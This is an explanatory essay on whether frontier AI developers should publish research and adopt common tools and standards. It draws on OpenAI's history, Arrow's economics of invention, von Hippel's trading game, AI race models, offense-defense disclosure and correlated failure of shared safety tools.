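# Open publication and common standards in AI research, and what competing developers share

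## What AI developers can share, and with whom

Open publication in artificial intelligence (AI) research means making a method or result available to anyone, in enough detail to check or reuse it. How much to publish matters most for the leading AI developers, the companies that train general-purpose models at or near the highest current capability. Some people argue that these companies should publish their research, above all on safety. They also want competitors to adopt common tools (software, tests or protocols that several of them use) and standards (written specifications or requirements that several organisations agree to follow). Opponents say that publication speeds up a race between companies, helps criminals and hostile states, or gives away an expensive lead. Critics of common standards fear that one mistake would affect everyone who adopts them, or that the rules would shut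 out newcomers.

The word "open" causes confusion in this debate because people apply it to very different things. A company can be open about its test scores and nothing else. Knowing how a model is made makes it easier to see what developers can share.

### How a language model is made

A language model is a program that predicts text. Engineers set up a neural network, a web of simple calculating units joined by connections of adjustable strength. A training procedure then sets the strengths from examples, so nobody writes the rules for predicting text. The strengths are numbers called weights or parameters, and a large model has billions of them.

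The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, divides AI development into stages. Developers first collect and clean the training data. In pretraining, the model then processes billions or trillions of examples. For text, the model predicts the next word, and the training procedure adjusts its weights to make the correct prediction more likely next time. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

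The resulting base model has learned a great deal but is awkward to use. If someone types in a question, it may produce a list of further questions, because questions on web pages often come in lists. Post-training addresses this problem. Engineers may continue training the model on a smaller set of good examples, which is called supervised fine-tuning. They may also use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and the training strengthens whatever led to the good ones. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers and pick the better one. A second model usually learns to predict their choices, and the language model is then trained using those predictions. When a computer can check an answer, as with a sum or a piece of code, automatic checks can replace human judgments.

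Developers alternate between post-training and testing until the model meets their specification. They then add the parts around the model, such as a chat window and filters for harmful requests. After releasing the product, they monitor how it behaves in use.

### Results, methods and everything in between

Alder is a fictional company that uses a fictional training technique called error replay. Its engineers collect the problems a model gets wrong in training and feed them back in altered form at widening intervals. With error replay, Alder's new model matches its old one in mathematics using a third less computing power.

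Alder can publish only the result, meaning the score and perhaps the saving. Rivals would then know that a cheaper method exists, which is of some use, but not how to reproduce it. If Alder publishes the method, including the intervals, the kinds of alteration and the versions that failed, a competent team could rebuild it. Releasing the code would save that team the work and clarify anything the paper left vague. Releasing the training data would let outsiders inspect it, including for private or copyrighted material.

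If Alder releases its model's weights, a practice known as open weights, anyone with the hardware can run the model, adapt it and remove its safeguards, and Alder can never recall it. But the weights do not reveal error replay. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, objects to calling such models "open source" because their makers typically release the weights without the training code or a clear account of the data. A rival might still capture some of the benefit of error replay by distillation, which means training its own model on the outputs of Alder's so that it acquires some of the same abilities. Bengio and colleagues point out that distillation can spread advanced capabilities even when the original weights stay closed.

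Test suites let everyone measure models in the same way, but publishing them can make them unreliable, because the questions end up in training data. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) omits results from BIG-bench, a public collection of tests, because staff found that parts of it had been included in GPT-4's training set.

Incident reports are hard to separate from the technical details a company wants to keep private. Suppose Alder learns that error replay makes models memorise people's addresses. Other companies that use a similar technique would want to know. But a warning specific enough to act on would have to describe the technique, at least in outline, and Alder's lawyers might prefer not to disclose it.

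The GPT-4 report also supplies a real case of a published result with a withheld method. OpenAI's engineers had forecast the model's final loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from small models that used at most one ten-thousandth of the computing power. They printed the form of the equation:

$$L(C) = aC^b + c$$

Here $L$ is the loss and $C$ is the computing power used in training; $a$ and $b$ describe how the loss falls as $C$ grows, and $c$ is the part of the loss that no amount of computing removes. A graph shows that the forecast matched GPT-4's actual loss. The GPT-4 Technical Report omits the fitted constants, and its graph sets GPT-4's computing power to 1, which hides the true amount. It mentions the optimisation methods that made such forecasts possible but does not describe them.

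Alder can also choose its audience. If it publishes to the world, criminals and rivals can read the work too. Academics can check a claim under contract, though the contract may restrict what they say afterwards. Alder would be sharing privately if it told only a few chosen competitors, or only a common body such as an industry association, about the memorised addresses. A common body can pool reports from all its members and remove the names. A government can keep the information secret and also act on it, for instance by ordering a product off the market. A smaller audience reduces the risk of misuse but leaves fewer people who might catch a mistake.

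### Capability methods and safety methods

A capability method lets a model do more, or makes it cheaper to train or run. A safety method makes a model behave as intended, or helps people find out whether it does. An obvious compromise is to publish safety methods and keep capability methods private. Alder would then keep error replay to itself, while a test of whether a model helps people build weapons would be published, perhaps without the most dangerous questions.

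RLHF fits neither category well. Researchers concerned with safety at OpenAI and DeepMind developed it in 2017 to convey goals that nobody could write down as a formula. A system that does what people want is safer than one that pursues a crude substitute, and it is also a much better product. OpenAI used human feedback to train InstructGPT, a model that follows instructions. According to *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023), it combined the InstructGPT data with newly written conversations to train ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022. Rivals also adopted feedback training. It is hard to say how much of ChatGPT's success came from the feedback and how much from a better base model and a convenient chat window, but few people would have paid for a system that responded to questions with more questions instead of answers.

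In a comparison by OpenAI, GPT-4 did equally well on average on multiple-choice exams before and after RLHF, so the feedback seems to have added little to what the model could work out. Post-training as a whole did improve factual accuracy and adherence to the behaviour that OpenAI wanted. RLHF therefore looks like a safety method if "capability" means exam performance, but it is clearly both a safety method and a capability method if the word means usefulness to a customer.

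The related technique that grades answers automatically has moved further from safety research into capabilities research. Bengio and colleagues say it improves performance in mathematics and programming, and they find that recent gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training. The forecasting work on GPT-4 could also count as either kind of research. OpenAI called accurate prediction of future capabilities important for safety and hoped the whole field would take it up, but the same predictions help a company prepare a training run too large to tune by trial and error.

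Any rule that developers should publish safety methods but may keep capability methods private requires someone to decide which methods belong in each category. This will usually be the company that owns the methods, which has a commercial interest in the decision.

### OpenAI's change of course, 2015 to 2023

The best-known retreat from openness is OpenAI's. In its founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) described itself as a non-profit that did not need to earn a return. It wanted the benefits of AI spread as broadly as possible, said researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish their work", and promised to share any patents with the world. OpenAI still described publishing at the top conferences as part of its regular work when it had 60 staff.

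The founders had already discussed limiting openness in private. Ilya Sutskever, the research director, wrote to Elon Musk, then co-chair, that "it will make sense to start being less open" as OpenAI got closer to building AI. He argued that everyone should benefit from AI once it was built, but that OpenAI did not need to share the science. Musk replied "Yup". Fortune (2024) dates the email to 2016, within about a year of the founding promise. The wording is clear enough, although OpenAI published the exchange during a legal dispute with Musk and the selection served its case.

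An early public version of the compromise between capability and safety followed in the OpenAI Charter of 2018. The company expected safety and security concerns to reduce its traditional publishing, and sharing safety, policy and standards research to become more important.

OpenAI first acted on it in February 2019, with a language model called GPT-2. It published a paper, a small version of the model and the code for generating text, but held back the full model of 1.5 billion parameters, the training code and the dataset of 8 million web pages. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI attributed the decision to concerns about malicious use, including misleading news articles, impersonation, spam and phishing, rather than to competition. The company called the decision an experiment and admitted that it might be wrong. It knew that some other researchers could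 reproduce the model, but hoped the decision would allow more time for discussion.

By May OpenAI had moved to what it called a staged release. MIT Technology Review describes this as a revision of the company's first stance, under which it would now release larger and larger versions until it reached the full one. In August 2019 OpenAI reported that four research institutions were studying the unreleased full model, on questions ranging from bias to use by terrorists. It also published a legal agreement for sharing models that others could copy. It had testified in Congress and begun work on publication norms with the Partnership on AI, a body of companies and civil-society groups. It had also spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Those talks were difficult because they required candour about proprietary systems and it was often unclear whom to approach at another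 organisation.

OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, including its weights, in November 2019. It had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", although one partner had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. In a survey by another partner, readers gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the version half its size, so releasing the full model seemed to add little danger. Both people who favoured caution and people who thought the danger exaggerated could cite the nine-month delay in support of their view, and there was no comparison case to show who was right. OpenAI also conceded that determined actors can replicate a model whether or not its maker releases it.

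From GPT-3 onward, as Björkegren recounts, OpenAI and much of the industry kept their weights closed and their training procedures secret. OpenAI made this change explicit in its GPT-4 report of March 2023. It disclosed that GPT-4 was a transformer, the standard design for language models, fine-tuned with RLHF, but gave no further details about the architecture, model size, hardware, computing power, dataset construction or training method. OpenAI published test scores, an account of the risks and a free software framework for running tests, and it planned to give more technical detail to additional third parties who could advise it on the trade-offs.

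Despite what OpenAI withheld in 2019, outsiders could read how GPT-2 worked and build their own versions, as several did. The GPT-4 report does not give enough detail for them to do the same. OpenAI also gave a new reason for withholding information, citing "the competitive landscape" alongside safety without saying which mattered more.

Sutskever was more direct a month later. Asked in Stanford eCorner's *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI* (2023) whether safety or the need for money had led OpenAI to become more closed, he said that the field was in a "competitive phase" and that models were not yet capable enough for safety to be the driver. He expected safety to become the obvious reason later, once a model could, for example, set up a biological laboratory by itself. Analytics India Magazine's *Stop Questioning OpenAI’s Open-Source Policy* also reports that he put competition first, and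 quotes him as saying of the earlier openness, "Flat out, we were wrong". This is one man's account, but it deserves some weight because safety would have been the more flattering answer.

Critics suspect that talk of safety served as cover for the retreat from openness. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) cites the journalist Karen Hao, who argues that unenforceable ethical statements mask departures from earlier openness. The paper also reports that "safe" and related words appeared on OpenAI's website 64 times in 2022 and 384 times in 2023. The timing is as consistent with a sincere change of concern as with Hao's argument, and raw counts also rise when a company posts more.

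The movement away from openness later partly reversed. In early 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a strong open-weight model, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman said that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about openness and that he favoured publishing more research (Fortune, *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’*, 2025). OpenAI later released open-weight models under the name gpt-oss. Developers can release open weights, like Alder's, without disclosing how they made them.

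Whether AI developers should share their work and whether they do are separate questions, but people often answer one with evidence about the other. OpenAI's turn towards secrecy under competitive pressure is evidence of what companies do, but it does not establish that secrecy was wise. Nor did its founding promise establish that openness was safe. Judging whether developers should share requires knowing how publication affects the pace of a race between them, the rate of invention and the chance that someone catches a dangerous error. Researchers can find out whether developers do share by counting their papers, asking the people who decide, and timing how long a technique takes to appear at a rival.

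## What economic and game-theoretic models say about publishing

The standard economic account of whether companies should share their discoveries comes from Kenneth Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), which starts from the fact that knowledge is expensive to produce and cheap to copy.

Suppose error replay, the training technique of the fictional company Alder, costs $100 million to develop and would save each of five companies, Alder included, $40 million in computing. Together the five would save $200 million by spending $100 million, so the technique is worth developing. But Alder alone would spend $100 million to save $40 million, so it won't develop it. If the technique cost only $30 million, Alder would develop it and keep it secret, and the other four companies would miss out on $160 million in total savings.

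Alder could try to sell the technique instead, but Arrow saw two obstacles. The first customer can pass the knowledge on for next to nothing, which destroys the seller's monopoly. A customer also cannot tell what the knowledge is worth until it has seen it, and by then it has the knowledge for free. Patents help only partly, because using an invention tends to reveal it and employees change jobs. Arrow gives the example of a metal found to resist heat. Its discoverer might charge people who use the metal, but the discovery also prompts other inventors to test related metals, and Arrow thought a law that made all of them pay would be unimaginably complex.

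Arrow concluded that private companies do too little research and that the world makes too little use of their findings. The shortfall is worst in basic research, whose results are used mainly to develop other inventions. He wanted governments and other nonprofit organizations to pay for more of it.

If copying knowledge costs nothing, everyone should have the knowledge that already exists, which is an argument for publication. But the same reasoning favours secrecy or patents for knowledge that does not exist yet, since a company that must give away its results has less reason to pay for them. A rule that forced Alder to publish would let everyone use its existing results, but it would worsen underinvestment in new research unless someone else funded the work. Theory alone cannot settle which effect is larger, so economists have had to measure them.

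These arguments all depend on copying being easy. If a rival needed a year and a skilled team to get error replay working from the published paper, Alder would lose less by publishing and the others would gain less. Arrow's model also assumes that the inventor gets nothing back from the people who copy, which is plainly false in some industries.

### Trading secrets with a rival

For *Cooperation Between Rivals*, Eric von Hippel (1988) interviewed managers at eleven American steel minimill companies, which melt scrap in electric furnaces. Managers at ten of them said that their staff routinely traded process know-how, sometimes with direct competitors. An engineer stuck on a problem would ring someone he had met at a conference. The other engineer would help if the information was useful but not vital to his own firm, and if the caller seemed able to return the favour one day. Some companies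 trained a competitor's workers for free. The exception was Quanex, whose managers said they had nothing to learn from the other firms. Von Hippel had added Quanex to the sample because other firms named it as unusual.

Von Hippel could not verify what people told him about their trades, though their accounts were detailed and very similar. The managers expected something in return for what they shared, and they could keep a secret when they wanted to. One firm earned an extra $140 a ton for several years from a rolling technique that nobody else had, until its production staff explained it to a competitor at an industry meeting.

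He explained the trading with a game. Alder and a rival, Birch, each start with one secret technique. A technique earns a company $R$ if both companies have it, and $R + \Delta R$ if only that company has it. With $R = 10$ and $\Delta R = 4$, in millions of dollars, the payoffs are as follows, with Alder's listed first.

| | Birch shares | Birch keeps its secret |
|---|---|---|
| Alder shares | 20, 20 | 10, 24 |
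| Alder keeps its secret | 24, 10 | 14, 14 |

If Alder and Birch both share, each has two techniques, each worth 10, for a total of 20. If neither shares, each has one technique worth 14. If Alder uses Birch's technique without sharing its own, Alder gets 14 from its own technique and 10 from Birch's, for a total of 24.

In a single round, Alder earns 4 more by keeping its secret, whatever Birch does. Birch is in the same position, so both keep their secrets and earn 14 when they could have earned 20. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player's best move leaves both worse off.

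The incentives change when Alder and Birch trade repeatedly. If Alder cheats, it gains 4 once, but Birch then stops sharing and Alder loses 6 in every later round. Von Hippel's condition for trading to be profitable in the long run is $R > \Delta R$. Under the standard theory of repeated games, if one act of cheating ends the trading for good, the chance of another round must also be at least $\Delta R / R$, which is 40 per cent here.

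If $\Delta R$ rises to 16, each company still gets 20 when both share, but gets 26 when both keep their secrets. Trading is now worse for both, and no amount of repetition or goodwill will bring it about. The edge seemed to grow and shrink in the aerospace industry, where engineers told von Hippel that they swapped most know-how freely, stopped when a big government contract was coming up, and started again once someone had won it. Just before a bid, a company has no time to reinvent what a rival knows, so the rival gains a great deal by being the only one to know it. An AI developer a few weeks from a major release may well be in the same position.

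Advocates of open publication should be careful with this result because it explains private sharing. If Alder had published error replay, it would have had nothing left to trade. The minimill engineers kept their know-how from outsiders and gave none to firms that had nothing to offer in return, which is hard on newcomers.

### When an accident at one company hurts the others

The case for sharing seems stronger for safety methods, because a disaster at one company can also hurt its competitors. Von Hippel mentions in passing that chemical companies might gain by telling rivals about the hazards of dioxin.

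Suppose a serious accident at Birch would cost Alder $300 million in lost customers and new restrictions, and Alder has a safety method that would cut the chance of that accident from 3 per cent to 1 per cent. Birch's adoption of the method is then worth $6 million to Alder, and this value, $H$, can be added to the game's payoffs. If exclusive use of the method is worth only $4 million to Alder, it gains by sharing the method even if Birch never shares anything in return. There is then no dilemma, so sharing doesn't depend on trust or repeated play.

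So companies have reason to share safety methods when $H > \Delta R$. Whether that condition holds depends on the accident and the method.

Catastrophic failures are rare, so Alder can't easily prove that its model is safer than Birch's. After one, customers may give up on AI products altogether, which makes $H$ large, or they may blame Birch alone and move to Alder, which makes $H$ negative because Alder profits from the accident. Everyday faults are easier to compare, since anyone can see when one model refuses a harmless request that another answers. A method that fixes such a fault therefore wins customers and has a large $\Delta R$, as does RLHF. The incentive to share is strongest for methods that prevent rare disasters without otherwise improving the product.

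Even in that case, the incentive to share is too weak, because $H$ includes only Alder's losses. If an accident at Birch would do $10 billion of damage to the public, Alder still counts only its own $300 million. Customers will not make up the difference. A comment on the online essay *On closed-door AI safety research* compares them to buyers of carbon-intensive goods, because each bears a tiny part of a risk to all humanity and so cares too little about reducing it. Arrow's problem also applies, since Alder pays the whole cost of developing a safety method but collects only part of the benefit. It might therefore share every method it has and still develop too few.

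The evidence on developers' behaviour also does not fit a simple prediction that they will share research. *On closed-door AI safety research* presents several accounts as strong evidence that leading developers keep some safety research internal, but its explanations of why are much more tentative.

### The race to the precipice

Minimills compete for decades, but in the best-known model of AI competition, the contest ends when one team wins. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes several teams trying to build the first very powerful AI, each of which can go faster by taking fewer precautions.

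Each team has a capability $c$ and picks a safety level $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is $c - s$, and the team with the highest score always wins. The winner's AI works with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1 - s$. A team gets 1 if it builds a working AI, $1 - e$ if a rival does, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. Here $e$ is enmity, or how much each team dislikes a rival's victory, and it ranges from 0 (the team does not care who wins) to 1 (it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

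Suppose there are two teams and each knows the other's capability. Alder leads Birch by $\Delta$. How safe can Alder afford to be?

If Alder chooses safety $s$, Birch can overtake it only by dropping its own safety below $s - \Delta$. Having won, Birch would get a working AI with a probability just under $s - \Delta$, so that is roughly its payoff. If Birch lets Alder win, its payoff is Alder's chance of success times the value to Birch of that success, or $s(1 - e)$. Birch therefore overtakes if

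$$s - \Delta > s(1 - e),$$

which simplifies to $s > \Delta / e$. Alder wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses

$$s = \frac{\Delta}{e},$$

or 1 if the lead is larger than $e$. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula, with the reasoning in a sentence.

Let $e = 0.5$. With a lead of 0.2, Alder chooses a safety level of 0.4. Birch could win only by choosing a level below 0.2, which would be worth no more to it than the 0.2 it gets if Alder wins ($0.4 \times 0.5$), so it has no reason to overtake. If Alder chose 0.6 instead, Birch could win with a level just under 0.4, which is better than the 0.3 it would get by losing. With a lead of only 0.05, Alder's safety level falls to 0.1, so the smaller lead raises the chance of disaster from 60 per cent to 90 per cent.

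This is a serious argument against publishing capability methods. If error replay accounts for 0.15 of Alder's 0.2 lead, publishing it produces this change.

Sharing can also reduce enmity ($e$). Armstrong and colleagues list it with building trust and merging projects as ways to do this, and they warn that secrecy hinders trust. But under the formula, $e$ would have to fall from 0.5 to 0.125 to keep safety at 0.4 with a lead of only 0.05. I would not expect publishing a training method to reduce enmity between commercial rivals that much.

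The result depends on the strong assumptions that there is only one prize, that the developer with the higher score always wins it, and that only the winner's precautions matter. If second place is nearly as good as first, a lead is no longer what allows a developer to take precautions.

### What rivals know about each other

A company can publish its test scores and keep its methods, as OpenAI did with GPT-4. In the race model this leaves the lead alone and changes what the other team knows about it. Armstrong and colleagues compared three situations: no team knows any capability, even its own; each team knows its own; and everyone knows everything. They drew the capabilities at random between 0 and a maximum $\mu$. When $\mu$ is large, talent decides the race and skimping on safety gains little. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

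| Maximum capability $\mu$ | Enmity $e$ | Nobody knows anything | Each knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

In every row of the table, the race is safest when teams don't know where they stand. A team without that knowledge can't tell whether taking less care over safety would win it the race or only add danger when it was already winning.

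The ranking of the other two columns depends on $\mu$ and enmity. A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks when it is weak, but a weak team wins only if its rivals are weak too. When teams also know each other's capabilities, the danger comes from close races, however strong the teams are. As $\mu$ grows, uniformly weak fields become rare faster than close races do, so open knowledge eventually becomes more dangerous than private knowledge. When $\mu$ and enmity are both low, private knowledge is more dangerous, as in the first row. The abstract's claim that danger increases the more teams know about each other is therefore stronger than the paper's results support.

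A later model changes the rule that the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, let luck play a part. Two states compete, and if their scores are $k_1$ and $k_2$, the first wins with probability

$$\frac{e^{mk_1}}{e^{mk_1} + e^{mk_2}}.$$

Here $e$ is about 2.718 and $m$ is the decisiveness of the race. A score advantage of 0.1 gives a 52 per cent chance of winning when $m = 1$, 65 per cent when $m = 6$ and 88 per cent when $m = 20$. As $m$ grows without limit, the formula for the leader's safety becomes the one in the older model.

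Public knowledge of capabilities now has two effects. It leads states to compete less when they discover a wide gap in capabilities, but to cut corners when the gap is narrow. Which effect is larger depends on how decisive the race is, measured by $m$. In a highly decisive race, the second effect can dominate, making public knowledge more dangerous than private knowledge. In a less decisive race, public knowledge is safer because neither side gains much by reducing its precautions for a small advantage. In the simulation that Emery-Xu and colleagues report, the safer of the two switches at about $m = 6$. Complete ignorance remains at least as safe as private knowledge throughout.

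The paper illustrates the benefit of openness with the missile race of the 1950s. American officials believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, so they hurried to build missiles. By 1961, when they learned of the mistake, the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The paper illustrates the opposite effect with Sputnik, the first satellite, whose public launch in 1957 pushed the United States to speed up a space program it had been pursuing slowly. These cases show that the mechanisms are plausible, but they don't test the model, because we can't observe what would have happened if the launch had been secret.

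If the model is right, openness about capabilities does the most good early in a technology's development, when effort translates poorly into success, and becomes more dangerous near the end. Applying this to AI requires a value for decisiveness, $m$, which Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge is difficult to quantify. The states in their model also cannot choose what to reveal, whereas real companies publish the scores that make them look good.

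Whether a bigger lead makes a race safer can depend on how hostile the rivals are. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models states that can deploy a technology before they know how to control its risks. When the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard holds back unless it catches up with the leader. Helping it catch up is then a bad idea, as in the older race model. But Emery-Xu and colleagues report that, in this line of work, a larger gap means more risk when the rivals are bitter enemies.

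A leader might also offer its knowledge in exchange for restraint. In *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a laggard agrees to stay away from one kind of technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The deal needs no outside enforcement, but when the rewards of being first are high, it works only if the gap between leader and laggard is moderate. Open publication would ruin the deal because the laggard could get the knowledge without giving anything up.

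### Openness about what?

Nick Bostrom, who had worked on the original race model, addressed publication directly in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He considered openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals separately, and reached different conclusions about them.

He thought more openness was mostly beneficial in the short run. The reasoning, which is close to Arrow's, is that once somebody has made a discovery, more people can use it at almost no extra cost, and they can build on it.

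Bostrom worried that openness about source code, science and possibly capabilities could leave several developers close together around the time very advanced AI arrives. Suppose the leader is six months ahead and discovers that its system needs four more months of safety work. It can stop to do the work and still finish first. If publication has cut its lead to one month, it will lose if it stops. Bostrom feared that a developer might then be unable to win while using any safety method that causes delay or limits performance.

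Openness about safety techniques and goals seemed better to him. Nobody knows in advance which developer will get there first, and publishing a safety method makes it available to whichever one does. The problem with publishing capability methods is that every developer can use those too.

The argument for protecting a lead assumes that the leader would use it to improve safety. In the race model the leader does, because it gets no payoff from a disaster and has no other use for the time. A real company could use a six-month lead to sign up customers or to extend the lead to twelve months. Someone who expects that has little reason to protect the lead, and may prefer several developers of similar strength to a single unaccountable one. Bostrom's conclusion also depends on whose welfare counts. People alive today, some of them ill, have more to gain from advanced AI arriving early than future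 generations do, and less to lose from a catastrophe.

### Spending safety on speed

Suppose Alder tests each new model for six months, and a published tool now finds the same faults in three. Alder can keep testing for six months and catch more faults, or it can release each model three months earlier with the same risk as before.

Robert Trager and colleagues modelled this trade-off between safety and performance in 2021. A developer can use a safety advance to increase safety at the same performance, performance at the same safety, or some of each, and competition pushes it towards performance. Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise one result: states choose more safety when the trade-off is more concave, which roughly means that the first precautions slow development only a little and later ones slow it more.

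The race between Alder and Birch shows how this can affect the case for publishing safety methods. Armstrong and colleagues did not work out the following variant, which changes their rules only slightly. Suppose a new method halves how much safety slows a team, so that a team's score is $c - s/2$. As before, enmity is 0.5 and Alder leads by 0.05.

Without the method, Alder's safety is 0.1. If both teams have it, the same reasoning as before gives only 0.2, even though the method halves what a team must give up for safety. If Alder alone has it, Alder can choose complete safety. Birch could then win only by lowering its own safety below 0.45, and it prefers the payoff of 0.5 it gets if Alder succeeds.

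In this race, publishing the safety method is better than not having it but much worse than leaving it with the leader, because Birch uses its copy to go faster and Alder has to respond. This result holds only if everyone knows who will win and the loser's system never runs. AI companies do not wait for a winner before releasing their products, and if Birch's model will be in use anyway, the public is better off if Birch has the method.

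Emery-Xu and colleagues found that safety fell in races where both sides' precautions affect the chance of disaster, because each side got only part of the benefit of its own care. They did not ask what would happen if one side gave its safety methods to the other, a question closer to the decision AI developers face than most of those studied with these models.

The effect of sharing a method therefore depends on how easily a company can use it to work faster. A faster way of testing saves time directly. A warning that error replay makes models memorise addresses is harder to use this way, because it mainly gives the recipient more work.

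### Attackers and defenders

All the companies in these models want their own systems to work, but publication also reaches people who want to do harm and people who want to stop them. Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe examined the balance between these two groups in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020).

They asked whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway, and whether attackers could understand and apply it. They also asked whether a good defence exists, whether people will put effort into finding it, and how hard it is to spread.

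A small calculation shows how these questions interact. Suppose a flaw would let attackers do $100 million of damage. If nobody publishes it, there is a probability $q$ that attackers find it by themselves, and no defender fixes anything. If someone publishes it, attackers certainly have it, but defenders prevent a fraction $f$ of the damage. Expected damage is $100q$ million dollars under secrecy and $100(1 - f)$ million under publication, so publication helps when

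$$f > 1 - q.$$

If attackers have an 80 per cent chance of finding the flaw anyway, defenders need to prevent only 20 per cent of the damage. If the chance is 10 per cent, they need to prevent more than 90 per cent.

Publishing a software flaw often favours defence, because other people are usually looking for the same flaw, and the company that wrote the program can repair it and send the repair to millions of machines in an update. Shevlane and Dafoe argued that people in AI had borrowed their views on disclosure from computer security, and that this was unsafe.

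Repairing a single program would not protect people from a published method for imitating a person's voice from a short recording. Banks that recognise customers by voice would have to change their procedures, and people would have to learn to distrust phone calls from relatives. That could take years, while a fraudster could use the method the same week. The effects of publishing may differ for a flaw that lets users talk a particular model out of its safeguards. The developer can retrain a model that it runs on its own computers, but not the downloaded copies of an open-weight model.

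The order in which people learn something also matters. A researcher who finds a flaw can tell the affected company first and publish after the repair, which raises $f$ before attackers read the paper. This works when the researcher can identify the defenders and there are few enough of them to keep a secret. It doesn't suit the voice method, because the defenders include nearly everyone who owns a telephone.

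## Arguments for and against common tools and standards

Competitors can read a published safety method and still ignore it or build something different. Advocates of common tools and standards want them all to use the same ones.

Competing developers could agree on a measurement, an interface, a process or a method. Suppose Alder, whose error replay makes models memorise people's addresses, meets its rivals. They could agree on a measurement, such as a test that counts how many real addresses a model reveals. They could agree on an interface, such as a single format through which outside testers reach every company's models. They could agree on a process, which would set what each company does and when, but not how it trains its models. For example, each company could let an outsider examine every model before release. Or they could agree on a method, such as running the same filter over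 their training data to remove the addresses.

### What companies and outsiders gain

If Alder reports that its model reveals an address in 2 per cent of test conversations and Birch reports 1 per cent, Birch's model may be safer, or Birch's testers may have given up sooner. A common test removes some of the doubt. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, credits shared tests such as ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures, with making results in mainstream AI publicly comparable. Using the same questions is not enough, because a model scores higher with more attempts or better software around it. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, therefore tests every model on its public dashboard in the same setup, as its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains.

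Common tools also save outsiders time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines an audit as an outside evaluation that uses non-public information to assess a developer against relevant standards and check its safety claims. Without a standard, the auditor must work out what Alder means by "safe" and learn Alder's software, then do the same at Birch. With a common interface, an academic can write a test for one company's model and run it on all the others.

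Outsiders currently check very little. *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), a study of people who build safety tests, found that companies rely heavily on internal evaluations and rarely share them. Navaie found no independent verification in ten papers on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue acceptable goals. Only one person coded the papers, and the true share with independent verification could be as high as 28 per cent, but even that would be low for research about preventing disasters. Common tools make checking cheaper, but somebody still has to be willing to do it and pay for it.

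Shared tools spare small developers some fixed costs. A filter that recognises abusive images costs about the same to build whether a company has ten employees or ten thousand, so a small company may go without one unless someone else provides it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, recommends shared filters to remove child sexual abuse material from training data. It describes the science in this area as comparatively mature and says the obstacles are standardisation, adoption and making safeguards hard for users to remove. More research by each company separately would do little to improve standardisation or adoption.

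Common tools save money for large developers too. If four developers each spend $10 million on nearly the same test of whether a model can help with biological weapons, three of those tests add little, and the developers could have spent that $30 million testing for something else. But if the four teams would have designed the test differently, the extra spending is useful because one team might notice something the others missed.

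A common minimum can also remove the reward for cutting corners on safety. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a lead of 0.05 and enmity of 0.5 left Alder with a safety level of 0.1. If a rule bars both companies from going below 0.6, Birch can overtake only if Alder chooses a level above 0.65. Alder can therefore choose 0.65 without being overtaken, and the chance of disaster falls from 90 per cent to 35 per cent, even though neither company has become more generous or less hostile.

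A common minimum standard works only if someone enforces it. Navaie, who proposes a stricter code for safety research, treats adoption as a coordination problem because whoever adopts the code first bears the burden while others carry on as before. A minimum standard must also require something outsiders can easily verify, such as an examination before release, rather than a promise to take care.

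The Singapore Consensus argues that all parties often benefit from agreeing on research priorities and sharing much of what they learn, at "little to no competitive cost". That is plausible for abuse filters, but less so for methods that also win customers, as RLHF did.

### One mistake in every system

Suppose four developers each use their own safety tool, and each has a 5 per cent chance of releasing a model with a serious defect. If these chances are independent, the probability that at least one developer releases such a model is $1 - 0.95^4$, or 18.5 per cent, and the probability that all four do is $0.05^4$, or 1 in 160,000.

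The developers then replace their tools with a single better one, which has a 2 per cent chance of letting the defect through. If it lets the defect through for one developer, it does so for all of them.

| | Four separate tools | One shared tool |
|---|---|---|
| At least one developer fails | 18.5% | 2% |
| At least two fail | 1.4% | 2% |
| All four fail | 1 in 160,000 | 2% |

Sharing the tool makes it nine times less likely that anyone fails and 3,200 times more likely that everyone does. Whether to share therefore depends on whether a single failure would be catastrophic. If the danger is that one model helps someone build a biological weapon, the shared tool is far better. If the danger is that every hospital loses its AI system on the same day, separate tools are better, because a hospital whose system fails can switch to another company's.

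Bank regulators face a similar problem. *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma* (2011) considers banks that spread their money over many assets. This makes each bank less likely to fail. But if they all spread it the same way, they hold the same assets and may fail together. The damage tends to grow faster than the number of failures. The paper suggests that regulators could reward banks for diversifying differently from one another.

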